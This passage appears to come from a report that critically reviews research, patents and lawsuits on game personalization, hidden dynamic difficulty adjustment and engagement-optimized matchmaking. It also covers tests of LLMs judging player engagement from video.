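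Software that could judge from video how engaged someone is would not have to rely on logs. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis, 2025) tested this on 80 minutes of footage from 20 first-person shooters. People had watched the clips and scrolled a mouse wheel up or down as their engagement changed. The models were given pairs of frames and classified whether engagement had risen or fallen. The best, GPT-4o with a few worked examples, averaged an F1 score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. A small image-recognition network trained on the footage scored 0.49, and always giving the more common answer scored 0.37. The 0.60 is a modest result, because random guessing would score nearly 0.5. Always giving the more common answer scores lower than guessing because F1 as measured here penalizes a model that never gives one of the answers.

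Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision–Language Models Understand Human Engagement in Games?*, asked three models to label one-second windows from nine shooter games as high or low engagement. Without examples, all three were right about 57% of the time, while always choosing the more common label for each game would have scored 67.2%. One model reached 75% when the researchers gave it access to its past mistakes on the same game. They describe this as correction, not a strict test on new material. Predicting changes in engagement remained difficult, and the best result was 58.8% against a baseline of 56.5%.

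The models' errors had a pattern. In one *Counter-Strike* clip, their answers tracked how colourful and busy the picture was, unlike the human ratings. The screen can be quiet at the tensest moment of a match, such as when the score is 15–14. Prompts based on psychological theories didn't help on their own, because the models tended to treat visible teammates as proof of social connection.

Both tests used GPT-4o and open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the results are weak evidence of what a company could build now. But a stronger model would still depend on the same labels, which came from viewers, and viewers' excitement may differ from the player's.

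### One prediction, two uses

If a model correctly infers that a player is frustrated, the game could offer a hint, suggest a break or make the next board easier, or it could raise the price of extra moves just when the player most wants them. A company that knows a player has paid before could show them monthly totals and offer a spending limit, or it could target them with a more expensive bundle. Li and colleagues classify purchases and helps used under "player loyalty", but someone who buys help on every level may be loyal, stuck or both. *Online gaming addiction?*, a survey of 175 online role-playing gamers and 90 people who did not play such games, linked motives for playing to addictive play. A studio could use the same questions to identify players who need support or players who will find it hardest to quit.

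Two systems with the same model of a player can act differently if their rewards differ. Suppose that for a frustrated player, an easier board leads to 1.2 more rounds and no spending, while an offer of extra moves leads to 0.3 more rounds and an average of 15 cents in spending. A system rewarded for rounds picks the easier board, while one rewarded for spending picks the offer. If the reward is rounds plus *w* times dollars spent, the system picks the offer when 0.3 + 0.15*w* is greater than 1.2, or when *w* is above 6.

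For this reason, rules about which features a company may use offer limited protection. Deleting the "frustrated" column does little if an embedding of recent play contains the same information unlabelled, and it also prevents the game from offering the hint. Limiting what the system may do with frustrated players, or what its reward counts, addresses the problem more directly.

### Does personalization serve taste?

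Defenders of personalization say that it mostly gives people what they like. Someone who enjoys slow puzzles gets slow puzzles, and a company that misjudges its players' tastes will lose them. This must often be true, because players differ, as the motive surveys show, and no single level suits both a child and an expert.

Hafnar and Demšar (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reasoning*, tested the idea in a small live trial. They released a match-three game in which GPT-4 used each player's last few results and ratings to class the player as unskilled, casual or great, and to set the next levels. A control group got levels with random settings within the same limits. Among 102 players, those with GPT-4's levels completed 55% of the levels they started, compared with 35% in the control group. But they rated the levels lower, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 4.22.

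Hafnar and Demšar point out that only people who finished a level could rate it, so unhappy players in the control group probably left without voting. When they counted each abandoned level as a zero, GPT-4's levels scored higher, 1.59 to 1.25. But this makes the rating partly a measure of completion, and it assumes that people who abandoned a level disliked it, when some may have stopped for unrelated reasons, such as their bus arriving.

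GPT-4 chose the first level before it knew anything about the player, yet 34% of players completed it, compared with 18% in the control group. A large part of the advantage therefore appeared before any personalization, perhaps because GPT-4 picked easier settings for beginners. The experiment shows that sensible levels beat random ones. To isolate the value of matching levels to taste, researchers would need a third group that played levels GPT-4 had chosen for other people.

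Logs also don't separate what players like from what they respond to. In a model of purchases, a player who buys extra moves after every narrow loss looks like someone who enjoys narrow losses. Companies that want to give players what they like can ask them directly, show them their profiles and let them correct any errors. Luo and colleagues call this open player modelling. Many players would object to a profile that described them as "likely to pay after losing twice", though few would mind one that said they prefer exploring to fighting.

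## Adjusting difficulty to keep people playing

A player model is useful only if the game can act on it, and difficulty is one of the easiest things for a game to change. Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) changes how hard a game is for one player based on that player's behaviour. Its early advocates wanted to stop people from getting bored or frustrated. Companies have since used it to get people to play more rounds, and under some conditions people play more rounds when the game is more frustrating.

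### Balancing challenge and skill

Robin Hunicke argued for DDA in a 2005 paper about Hamlet, a system that Hunicke and Chapman also describe in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*. The argument is based on flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity. People lose that absorption when a task is much too hard or much too easy for them, so a game should get harder at about the pace the player improves. A fixed setting can't do this for everyone, because people start with different skills and learn at different speeds.

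Hamlet ran inside the shooting game *Half-Life* and monitored players for "flailing", repeatedly running short of something they need, such as health. It modeled the damage a player takes in each time step as random, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Over *t* steps, the total damage roughly follows a normal distribution with mean *t*μ and standard deviation σ√*t*. The risk of a shortfall is the chance that this total exceeds the player's remaining health. For a player with 45 points of health who loses an average of 3 points a second, with a standard deviation of 4, the risk is about 12% over the next ten seconds and 50% over the next fifteen.

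When the risk was high, the design allowed Hamlet to leave a health pack nearby, weaken the enemies already attacking, or change enemies that had not yet appeared. Players were less likely to notice changes to enemies they had not yet seen, but the effects were harder to predict. Hunicke and Chapman wanted to hide the adjustments because an enemy that suddenly shoots worse makes the game world less believable.

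Designers could use Hamlet for different aims. A "comfort zone" policy would keep players at around half health, while a "discomfort zone" policy for experienced players would keep them at 15 or 20% most of the time. Hunicke and Chapman planned to test the system with heart-rate monitors and to count it a success if players stayed as excited as before while surviving longer, but their paper gives no results. Designers can conclude from the idea of flow that they should help a struggling player, but not how much help to give.

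### Difficulty as an optimization problem

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Xue, Wu and colleagues at Electronic Arts described a system that adjusts difficulty to maximize the total number of rounds a player can be expected to play before quitting or finishing. They objected that earlier systems helped players through one bad moment at a time without considering the whole game.

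The method suits games with numbered levels, where players must win one level to unlock the next. A player's state is the level *k* and the attempt *t*, such as the third attempt at level 50. A player who wins and stays moves to the first attempt at the next level. One who loses and stays moves to the next attempt at the same level, and anyone else has left the game. Let *w* be the chance of winning, *q* the chance of quitting after a win and *c* the chance of quitting after a loss. The expected number of rounds from a given state, including the current one, is then

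*R*(*k*, *t*) = 1 + *w*(1 − *q*) × *R*(*k* + 1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*) × *R*(*k*, *t* + 1).

The 1 counts the current round, and the other two terms count the rounds that follow a win and a loss. The algorithm starts at the end of the game, where no rounds remain, and works backwards, choosing the best *w* for each state. This procedure is called dynamic programming.

In this formula, *R* changes linearly with *w*, so the best win chance is always at one end of the range the game allows. The algorithm picks the easiest board if (1 − *q*) × *R*(*k* + 1, 1) is larger than (1 − *c*) × *R*(*k*, *t* + 1), and the hardest board if it is smaller. A designer aiming for flow would choose a balanced board in between, but that never gives a higher *R*.

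For example, suppose a game can set a player's chance of winning a board anywhere from 15% to 75%, and that 2% of players quit after each win and 8% after each loss. The easiest board keeps people playing longest if a player who reaches the next level will play more than about 12 more rounds. Otherwise, the hardest board does. The system therefore gives easy boards to players with hundreds of levels ahead, and hard boards to players who are near the end or just before a level that makes many people quit.

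Xue and colleagues estimated the quitting rates from the share of past players at each level and attempt who then stayed away for seven days. They used nothing else about the player, so two people on their fourth attempt at level 50 got equally hard boards whatever their skill. The churn models in the previous section would distinguish between these players but would complicate the calculation.

The team tried the system in one of the company's match-three puzzle games, in which players swap pieces to line up three of a colour. Each board came from one of 100 random seeds, the starting numbers that determine how the game arranges the pieces. At one level, players won 75% of rounds on the easiest seed and 15% on the hardest, so a win would take an average of 1.3 attempts on the easiest and 6.7 on the hardest. Before each round, a server picked a seed at random from the five that best matched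 the target win rate. Xue and colleagues wanted a method that players could not see. Players would have noticed a lower target score on their next attempt, and their eventual win would have meant less to them.

In live tests against a control group that got random boards, the system raised the number of rounds played by 4.4 to 7.9% and time spent playing by 4.4 to 9.0%, depending on the phase of the test and the type of phone. Revenue from purchases did not change significantly, and Xue and colleagues suggest that the players the system retained were unlikely to spend much. The share of players given the system's boards grew from 10% to 40% and then 70%, and the last phase had run for about four months when they wrote, so the gain was more than a brief novelty effect. They do not report how often the system chose easier or harder boards, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from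 each.

### When winning ends play

The last level of a game shows most clearly what a reward for rounds can favour. Winning there ends play, so the term for rounds after a win disappears. If *w* and *c* stay the same on every attempt, the expected number of rounds is

*R* = 1 / (1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*)).

If players have a 10% chance of quitting after each loss, they play an average of 1.8 rounds on a level they win half the time and 3.6 rounds on a level they win 20% of the time. A system rewarded for rounds played would therefore make the last level as hard as it could, and players would lose the extra rounds.

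This assumes that players are no more likely to quit after losing on the harder level than on the easier one. If the harder level raises the chance of quitting after a loss to 50%, it yields only 1.7 rounds, slightly fewer than the easier level. Below about 44%, the harder level earns the higher reward, even though many more players quit without winning. At 20%, it yields 2.8 rounds, but only 56% of players who start it go on to win, compared with 91% on the easier level, where the chance of quitting after a loss is 10%.

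Whether the reward favours ease or frustration therefore depends on what makes players quit. Xue and colleagues assume that quitting rates do not depend on the chance of winning. Their model allows for growing frustration, because the rates can rise with each failed attempt, but it treats a loss on a hopeless board the same as a loss on a fair one. If hopeless boards drive more people away than fair ones do, the model will overestimate the benefit of using them. A studio could check this by assigning boards at random and measuring how many people quit after losing on each kind.

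Xue and colleagues guarded against some bad solutions. They counted rounds partly so that the optimizer could not score well by making the game so easy that players rushed to the end. They also capped the model at 30 attempts per level, in case it recommended keeping players stuck for unrealistically long. The cap limits how long the system can gain from stalling a player, but it still allows many losses on a single level.

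### What happened when a company made its boards easier

The best evidence on how players respond comes from an experiment with a hand-written rule. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses data from the experiment, which a company ran in its own free-to-play match-three game. The data cover about 330,000 players and 79 million rounds.

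Easier boards could reduce the game's revenue, because players could buy coins to spend on "extras", which made a level easier, or on new lives when they ran out. From level 40 on, the game also had a gate every 20 levels, where players had to wait five days or pay about a dollar in coins. People were more likely to abandon the game after clearing the level before a gate than after other levels. An optimizer that maximized rounds played might therefore learn to keep players from reaching the gate, for the same reason that it would keep them from finishing a last level.

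The company's rule applied to players who had passed level 20 and played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. For players just under 20 rounds, it raised the chance of same-coloured pieces appearing together by 20% and the chance of useful special pieces by 10%. For those who had played five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100% and 45%. The software recalculated the adjustment every midnight from the previous seven days of play. Unlike Hunicke's idea of matching challenge to ability, the rule took no account of skill, so an expert back from a week's holiday got the easiest boards.

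The company randomly assigned 41.8% of eligible players to the rule, and the rest kept the standard boards. The table compares the groups on the first day of treatment and shows how many players returned afterwards.

| Measure | Standard boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
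| Players who returned within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Players who returned within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Rounds in which the player used an extra | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Rounds at a gate in which the player spent money | 0.11% | 0.12% |

Over 30 days, players in the treated group played on one more day than the control group and completed ten more rounds, which Ascarza and colleagues describe as an increase of about 20% in engagement. The treated group also spent more, starting on the first day, although the company had expected people to spend more when the game was harder.

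People with easier boards used less paid help per round because they needed it less, but they played more rounds and were more willing to pay at gates. Real-money payments at gates rose about 18% from a very low base, and the evidence for this rise is moderate (p = 0.025). The evidence that players spent more coins at gates is much stronger. Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the rule brought in an extra 7 or 8 cents per player over 30 days, mostly from purchases. They used industry averages for advertising revenue because the company did not share its own.

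Players who paid a dollar to pass a gate may have been enjoying the game and happy to pay to continue. Or a run of easy wins may have made a five-day wait feel intolerable, so that they bought something they would not have wanted on a calmer day. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it recorded purchases but not whether players were glad of them afterwards.

The effect also varied between players. People who had spent money early in the game brought in more than twice as much extra revenue as the average player. Among people who had failed the same level many times, days and rounds played rose more than average, but overall spending did not rise more than average. A system rewarded for rounds could therefore increase its reward by helping players who were stuck, while one rewarded for revenue could gain more by helping past spenders, particularly those far from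 a gate, who could build up more progress before reaching it.

The study is a strong test of whether making a game easier keeps people playing, because the company assigned players at random and the sample was very large. But it covered people who had already begun to drift away, so it provides little evidence about keen players, who might resent an easier game. Nobody got harder boards, so the study can't show at what point making the game easier stops helping. It also doesn't cover what happens when the help ends. Ascarza and colleagues raise the possibility that players who have had easy boards learn less and struggle once the normal difficulty returns.

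The study didn't measure enjoyment, well-being or regret, or whether players minded the secret adjustment. The higher return rate could mean that people had a better time, but the playtime evidence in an earlier section showed that hours played are a poor guide to whether people are better off. The experiment shows how players react to easier boards, but because people wrote the rule by hand, it doesn't show what a trained system would have done.

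### Adjusting attempt by attempt

The system that Li and colleagues tested decided whether each attempt passed or failed, and could make the game harder or easier. It used a survival model, which estimates a player's risk of quitting on a given day by multiplying a baseline risk by a factor that depends on how hard the player has found the game compared with expectations. That factor changes with time spent in the game, so a difficulty that drives away a beginner may matter less two weeks later.

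The system was greedy: it picked the outcome with the lowest immediate risk of the player leaving and ignored what would follow. Xue and colleagues had criticized earlier DDA for this. On a last level, however, a greedy system could be better for the player. A win that ends the game adds no future rounds, so a system that optimizes for all future rounds has no reason to grant it. A greedy system would grant the win if another failure was more likely to make the player leave. The danger is to players who find the game too easy. If the model associates easy progress with leaving, the system can make them fail attempts they would otherwise have passed, and they will think they played badly.

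*Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Mi and Gao, 2025) describes a simpler method, which measures how long someone plays in each unit of time. If playing time keeps falling within one challenge, such as a fight or a race, the system treats this as a sign that the challenge is too hard and makes it easier. If playing time keeps falling from one challenge to the next, the system treats this as a sign that the game is too easy and makes it harder. It makes no adjustments at the start of the game or during the first attempts at each challenge, when most players are still motivated.

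Mi and Gao tested this on 100 people aged 19 to 29, who played seven games of different genres over six weeks. Everyone tried three versions of each game: one without adjustment, one that changed only the overall skill of computer-controlled characters, and the full system, which adjusted specific features such as an enemy's speed or chance of hitting. The full system had the longest playing time and the highest scores on an engagement questionnaire. The reported test statistic of 14 is the largest possible when three versions are ranked across seven games, which suggests that Mi and Gao compared each game's averages and that the versions ranked in the same order in every game.

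The consistency is encouraging, but playing time triggers the adjustment and is also one of the main measures of success, so a system that was merely good at prolonging play would do well. The questionnaire is a useful check because it asks players about their experience, but it covers immersion, presence, flow and absorption, and people can be absorbed in something they later wish they had stopped. Playing time can also fall for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a player going to bed, and the system would still change the game in response.

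Mi and Gao also treat hiding these adjustments as part of good design. Their system avoids changing attributes that players can see, such as their character's fixed statistics, because visible help would spoil the experience. It may slightly raise less obvious quantities, such as the player's chance of landing a hit.

### The patent on undetectable adjustment

Electronic Arts sought patents on this kind of adjustment. A patent the company received in May 2019 covers changing a game according to the predicted chance that a player will stop, and its abstract describes the adjustment in some versions as "undetectable by a user", according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*. All five researchers on the match-three paper are also inventors on a related application, Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2018), *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters within a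 video game*. The company obtained a patent under that title in 2022.

The application uses racing games to explain why the adjustments should be secret. Some of these games speed up a player who has fallen behind and slow down one who is winning, and players notice because their car behaves inconsistently. Aghdaie and colleagues propose changing things that are harder to spot, such as an enemy's health when the game doesn't display it. They also list a character's speed, throwing accuracy and jumping height, and how quickly the controls respond, as possible adjustments.

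The application also states that the longer someone plays a game, the more likely it is that they enjoy it, and then describes a system for making people play longer. This is Goodhart's problem again, because the extra rounds someone plays on a game's last level can just be extra losses.

Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent does not show that Electronic Arts used DDA in its games. In November 2020, however, three players brought a class action in California, *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020), alleging that the company had used it in the *FIFA*, *Madden NFL* and *NHL* series since the 2017 editions, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *EA faces yet another class-action lawsuit connected to loot boxes*. The dispute centred on Ultimate Team, a mode in which people build a squad from randomized packs of athletes, which they can buy. The plaintiffs argued that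 hidden difficulty adjustments made people think their squads were weaker than they were, so they bought more packs.

Electronic Arts called the claims baseless. The plaintiffs dropped the case on 11 February 2021 (PocketGamer.biz, *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*). In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, EA says it gave the plaintiffs detailed technical information and access to its engineers, and that this confirmed Ultimate Team contained no such system. EA acknowledged owning a patent but said the technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be" (PC Gamer, *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*).

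The dismissal counts in the company's favour, because the plaintiffs had a financial interest in continuing and dropped the case after seeing technical evidence. But no court ruled on the facts, and other players cannot inspect that evidence. The company's denial also covers only the three sports series and, more generally, giving anyone an advantage or disadvantage in online multiplayer modes. It does not rule out the hidden adjustments that Xue and colleagues describe in the company's mobile puzzle game, which people play alone.

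Xue and colleagues' system maximized the number of rounds played and left revenue unchanged, while the lawsuit described a system that made people lose in order to sell them packs. Ascarza and colleagues found that easier boards increased spending, which weakens the assumption that a company always earns more by making its game harder. But they studied a solo puzzle game, and someone who loses to a rival with a better squad may have a stronger motive to buy.

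Secrecy makes such disputes hard to settle even when the company is telling the truth. A player who loses three close matches in a row can't tell bad luck from an adjustment that the software was designed to hide. When a company adjusts difficulty in some of its games and denies doing so in others, players have to take its word, because only its own engineers can check.

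## Matching players against each other

A puzzle game can give one person an easier board without affecting anyone else. In a competitive game, the difficulty comes mostly from the opponent, so making a match easier for one player makes it harder for the other. Matchmaking software chooses who plays whom, which gives it some control over who loses. Most of it is designed to create even matches, but software that maximizes engagement would sometimes arrange uneven ones on purpose.

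### Estimating skill

To arrange an even match, the software needs an estimate of each player's skill. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 gives every player a positive number *r* and sets the chance that player *i* beats player *j* at *r*ᵢ / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ). A player rated 3 therefore has a 3 in 4 chance of beating a player rated 1.

The Elo system predicts each result from the gap between the two players' ratings, then adjusts both ratings, with larger changes for more surprising results. In the usual chess version, a player rated 1500 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1700. If a single match can move a rating by at most 20 points, an upset raises the weaker player's rating by about 15 points, while the expected defeat lowers it by about 5. Glicko, a later system, also tracks how uncertain each rating is. TrueSkill handles team games, and Microsoft's *TrueSkill 2* (2018) adds information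 from shooting games, such as kills, experience and a player's tendency to quit.

The choice of performance measure matters because some players lower their rating on purpose to get easier opponents. Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes this problem in the company's shooter series *Call of Duty*. If the rating used the ratio of kills to deaths, players could lower it by killing their own characters. Counting only deaths caused by enemies would stop that, but the ratio would still be the same for anyone with ten kills and one death, whether they played the whole match or only the last minute.

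Players would have losing streaks even if their ratings were perfect. If every player had a 50% chance of winning each match, about 3% of players would lose all of their next five. A matchmaker that also uses recent results could try to break those streaks.

### Pairing players by their risk of leaving

EOMM, the engagement-optimized matchmaker, assumes that an opponent affects a player's risk of leaving only through the result of the match. This simplifies the prediction, but it treats a narrow loss to an equal the same as a crushing loss to an expert. For each possible pair, Chen and colleagues calculate

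*cost*(*i*, *j*) = Σ P(*result*) × (*i*'s risk after that result + *j*'s risk after it).

Figures from an Electronic Arts game show how the calculation can favour an uneven match. Suppose two strong players have each just lost twice, and two weaker players have each just won twice. Leaving draws aside, a player with two losses has a risk of quitting of about 2.7% after a win and 5.1% after a third loss. For a player with two wins, the risk is 3.7% after another win and 4.9% after a loss. A win therefore lowers the risk more for the players on losing streaks.

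If players of equal skill face each other, the four players' risks of quitting add up to 16.4 percentage points. If each strong player instead faces a weak one and wins 80% of the time, the sum falls to 15.7, so EOMM would choose the uneven matches. But if the weak players were the ones on losing streaks, uneven matches would raise the sum to 17.1, and EOMM would keep the matches even. Matching players on losing streaks with weaker opponents helps the weakest players least, because there is nobody weaker for them to play.

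Four players can be paired off in three ways, but 20 players can be paired off in more than 650 million. To avoid checking every combination, Chen and colleagues treat the players as points and connect every two with a line, whose weight measures how undesirable that pair is. They then choose lines so that each player is in exactly one pair and the total weight is as small as possible, a problem mathematicians call minimum-weight perfect matching. Known algorithms can solve it in time that grows with the cube of the number of players, so doubling the pool multiplies the work by about eight at worst.

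### When fair matches are best, and when they are worst

Chen and colleagues also worked out when equal matching is the best policy for engagement. Suppose a player's risk of leaving depends only on the result of the next match. Equal matching is then best if

*c*(win) + *c*(loss) > 2 × *c*(draw),

where *c* is the risk of leaving after each result, and worst if the inequality is reversed. The reasoning is that equals draw more often. If 3% of players leave after a win, 5% after a loss and 3.5% after a draw, a decisive match costs 8 points and a draw costs 7, so the matchmaker should seek draws. If draws bored people and 4.5% left after each one, a draw would cost 9 points, and pairing equals would be the worst possible choice.

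In Electronic Arts' game, however, about 20% of matches were draws regardless of the gap in skill. If players' risk of quitting depended only on their next result, it would be the same for every pair, and random matching would do as well as any other method. EOMM's advantage in that game must therefore come from differences in players' histories, as in the example of the four players.

Chen and colleagues estimated the advantage with a simulation built from 36.9 million one-on-one matches. In each round they filled a pool with players whose histories came from the data, paired them, and drew the results from the skill model. A churn model then determined who stopped playing for at least eight hours. They ran 10,000 rounds for each pool size and each method.

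In pools of 200 to 500 players, EOMM kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than skill matching. With 400 players, EOMM kept 209.4, skill matching kept 207.4, and a method designed to lose as many players as possible kept 206.7. In this simulation, therefore, the choice of opponents made little difference to how many players stayed.

In pools of 100, skill matching kept more players than EOMM, 52.5 to 51.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance has more influence in a small pool and that there are fewer ways to pair the players. But the simulation used the same models to pair players and to determine who quit, so EOMM should have kept more players at every pool size, barring bad luck. Its shortfall was statistically significant after 10,000 rounds, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Including the pool of 100 would roughly halve EOMM's average gain, to about 0.3%.

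The simulation also defines leaving over a very short period of eight hours, which is close to the same-day metric that Gong warned could reward a system for making losing players keep losing.

### Giving losses to players who can bear them

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2026), in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, study a matchmaker that plans over many rounds. (The lead author, Mingliu Chen, is not the Chen who led the EOMM research.) In the simplest version of their model, players are either strong or weak. A strong player always beats a weak one, players of equal strength each win half the time, and anyone who loses twice in a row quits for good. Engagement is the number of matches a player finishes without quitting afterward.

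Let *W* be the number of future matches that a player can expect to survive under equal matching after a win, and *L* the number after a loss. A player who has just won will survive the next match, win or lose, so *W* = 1 + ½*W* + ½*L*. A player who has just lost survives the next match only by winning it, so *L* = ½(1 + *W*). The solution is *W* = 5 and *L* = 3.

Suppose two strong players have just lost and two weak players have just won. With equal matching, the strong players can expect 3 more matches each and the weak players 5 each, a total of 16. If the matchmaker instead pairs each strong player with a weak one for a single round, then returns to equal matching, the total rises to 20. The strong players win, so each survives that match and can expect 5 more, for a total of 6. The weak players lose but stay, so each survives that match and can expect 3 more, for a total of 4.

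The gain comes from giving the losses to players who won't quit over them. Either strong player would have quit after another loss, while the weak players could each lose once and stay. All four are still playing after that round, compared with an average of three under equal matching.

A matchmaker that maximizes the total would repeat this over many rounds. Each time a weak player recovered by beating another weak player, the matchmaker would pair them with a strong player who needed a win, so that they would lose. The table shows how many more matches the players in this example can expect to play before quitting.

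| Policy | Each strong player | Each weak player | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal matching throughout | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| One uneven round, then equal matching | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| The policy with the highest total | 9 | 3 | 24 |

The last policy raises total engagement by 50% over equal matching, and Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei prove that no policy can gain more in this model. But weak players leave sooner than they would under equal matching. They can tolerate any single loss, but not being regularly used to give other players wins. A company that looked only at total engagement would see a large improvement and miss that half of its players were worse off.

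The model overestimates the effect because in real games weak players sometimes beat strong ones. The largest possible gain shrinks as strong players' advantage shrinks, and it disappears when skill no longer affects the result.

### Why the gain cannot keep growing

Chen and colleagues suggested in 2017 that EOMM's advantage would compound. If EOMM keeps 0.7% more players after each match, it should have kept about 15% more after 20 matches, since 1.007²⁰ ≈ 1.15, and the advantage should keep growing.

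Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei prove that total engagement is finite under any policy, so the benefit of better matching is also finite. The weakest players win at most half their matches, whoever they face. If people are likely to quit after some number of consecutive losses, each of these players has at least a fixed minimum chance of quitting during every run of that many matches, so their expected number of matches is finite. Once they have quit, the next-weakest players become the weakest, and the same argument applies to them.

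The proof rules out endless growth but allows a 15% lead after 20 matches. However, only about 52% of players in the EOMM simulation continued after each match, and at that rate about two in a million would still be playing after 20. Real players who last that long are unusually keen, so there is little reason to expect the average effect to hold for them. Chen and colleagues also drew a new pool for every round, so they never simulated 20 matches in a row.

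For a more realistic estimate, Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei used data from 5.4 million matches on the chess site Lichess, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). They estimated how recent wins and losses affect the chance of quitting, then calculated the best matchmaking policy for players of many skill levels. This policy raised engagement by 4% to 6% compared with skill matching, and by 3.2% to 6.9% when they varied the mix of strong and weak players.

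Very little of this came from planning ahead. A short-sighted policy that maximized only the number of players left after the next match came within 0.3 percentage points of the best policy in these variations, as long as it broke ties well. Random matching did worse than skill matching in every variation, by up to 7.8%.

The Lichess result is a calculation, and nobody tested the new pairings on real players. So it assumes that losing streaks cause people to quit, rather than just coming before they quit, and that players would react to arranged mismatches as they did to the mismatches in the data. Chess players can see their opponents' ratings, and some might object to a string of games against much stronger or weaker players.

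Lei told INFORMS that careful matchmaking can extend participation "without sacrificing overall balance". A player's wins and losses may balance over a long period, but the gains in the two-level model come from arranging some unbalanced matches, whose winner is certain in advance.

### Bots and paying to win

A game can also give losing players easy wins by matching them with bots, which are opponents controlled by software. In Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei's model, a share α of the players who have just lost face a bot, and their chance of leaving after that match, *p*(α), depends on how common bots are. With equal matching for everyone else, the chance that a player who has just lost will stay is

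α(1 − *p*(α)) + (1 − α)/2.

Suppose *p*(α) is half of α, so that players mind bots more as they meet more of them. Without bots, 50% of players stay. When half of them face a bot, 62.5% stay, but adding more bots drives away more players than it retains. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei prove that a matchmaker free to arrange uneven human matches never benefits from a larger share of bots than equal matching needs, because some players can win against weaker humans instead. On the Lichess data, better matching reduced the percentage of bots by 3%. A 2022 abstract of the same research gave a reduction of 15%, so the estimate may depend heavily on details of the model.

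The researchers also studied pay-to-win, where people can buy an advantage over other players. In the model, some weak players who have just lost pay for a subscription that makes them as good as the strong players. If at least half the players were strong to begin with, this lowers total engagement, though the company may still profit if the subscription is expensive enough. If nearly everyone is weak, it can raise engagement, because the matchmaker can't arrange uneven matches without some strong players.

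Adding subscription revenue to the objective makes the best policy give weak opponents to paying strong players before non-paying ones. This preference follows from the reward, even if nobody writes a rule that favours paying customers.

### What happened when Activision loosened its matching

The best public evidence on real players comes from a test Activision ran in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III* in early 2024. For a month, the company gave skill less weight, but still some, when matching half of its North American players, so that lobbies could contain a wider range of ability. The other half stayed on the standard settings.

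Activision then divided players into ten groups by skill. With looser matching, fewer players returned within 14 days in every group except the most skilled, where more returned. Players in eight of the groups became more likely to quit during a match. Lopsided results, which Activision defines as a score gap of more than 30 in one popular mode, became more common for everyone. The bottom 20 to 30% of players got fewer kills per minute, while the top 10% got more.

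Other tests had similar results. In one, on an earlier game, Activision tried to protect the weakest 25% of players by loosening matching only for the rest, but player numbers still fell within two weeks. The company also says quitting mid-match has a strong negative correlation with how much fun players report in surveys, so the extra quitting probably reflects worse matches as well as lost engagement.

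Activision had an interest in the result, since some players had been complaining about skill matching for years. It grouped players by their average skill rating during the test rather than before it, so the change in matching may have affected which skill group they ended up in. Friends from the two halves of the test could also play together, which makes the comparison less clear. Activision acknowledges that the effect on returns "may appear small" but expects it to compound as weak players leave and the next-weakest take their place at the bottom, though a one-month test can't show this.

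These results concern a different policy from the one studied in the research on engagement-optimized matching, so they don't directly contradict it. Activision loosened a constraint, which made opponents more random, but it did not choose mismatches according to which players would keep playing after a loss. On the Lichess data, random matching also did worse than skill matching. The test casts doubt on the EOMM simulation, where random and skill matching did about equally well, although a team shooter may differ from a one-on-one game. It also suggests that weak players leave when they lose more often, and an optimized policy would have to prevent those departures or outweigh them with gains elsewhere.

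Activision also tried tighter skill matching in the same game. Quitting fell for 90% of players, and weaker players performed better, but highly skilled players had a worse time. The company did not adopt the change, so reducing quitting for as many players as possible was presumably not its only goal. Perhaps it cares about variety for everyone, or gives extra weight to highly skilled players, who may play more, spend more or attract an audience. In its white paper, Activision says only that it was seeking "a balance".

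### A patent on matching players to sell them things

Activision received a patent in October 2017 on matchmaking that encourages small in-game purchases. The system would pair a less experienced "junior" player with an expert who uses an item the company sells, according to the abstract quoted in PC Gamer's *Activision wins patent that uses matchmaking to make you want to buy*. The aim was to make the junior player want to buy the item. After a purchase, the system could place the buyer in a match where the new item was especially effective, so that they would feel satisfied and buy again, according to CharlieIntel's *Patent reveals Activision uses matchmaking to encourage players to buy more microtransactions*.

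That second step is the clearest case of manipulation in the design. Buyers would think they were judging the item on its merits, but the software would have picked a match to make it look good. Buyers might enjoy the match, but most would probably object if they learned why they were in it.

CharlieIntel's headline overstates what the patent shows. As with Electronic Arts' difficulty patent, owning a method does not prove that the company used it. Gwaltney (2017) reported in *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* that Activision called the filing exploratory and said that a research team had made it in 2015, independently of its game studios, and that it had "not been implemented in-game". According to Kotaku Australia's *Activision Patents Matchmaking That Encourages Players To Buy Microtransactions*, a community manager at Bungie, the studio behind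 *Destiny 2*, also said that none of the patented functions appeared in *Destiny*. None of this reporting includes evidence that any game used the system.

### What the denials cover

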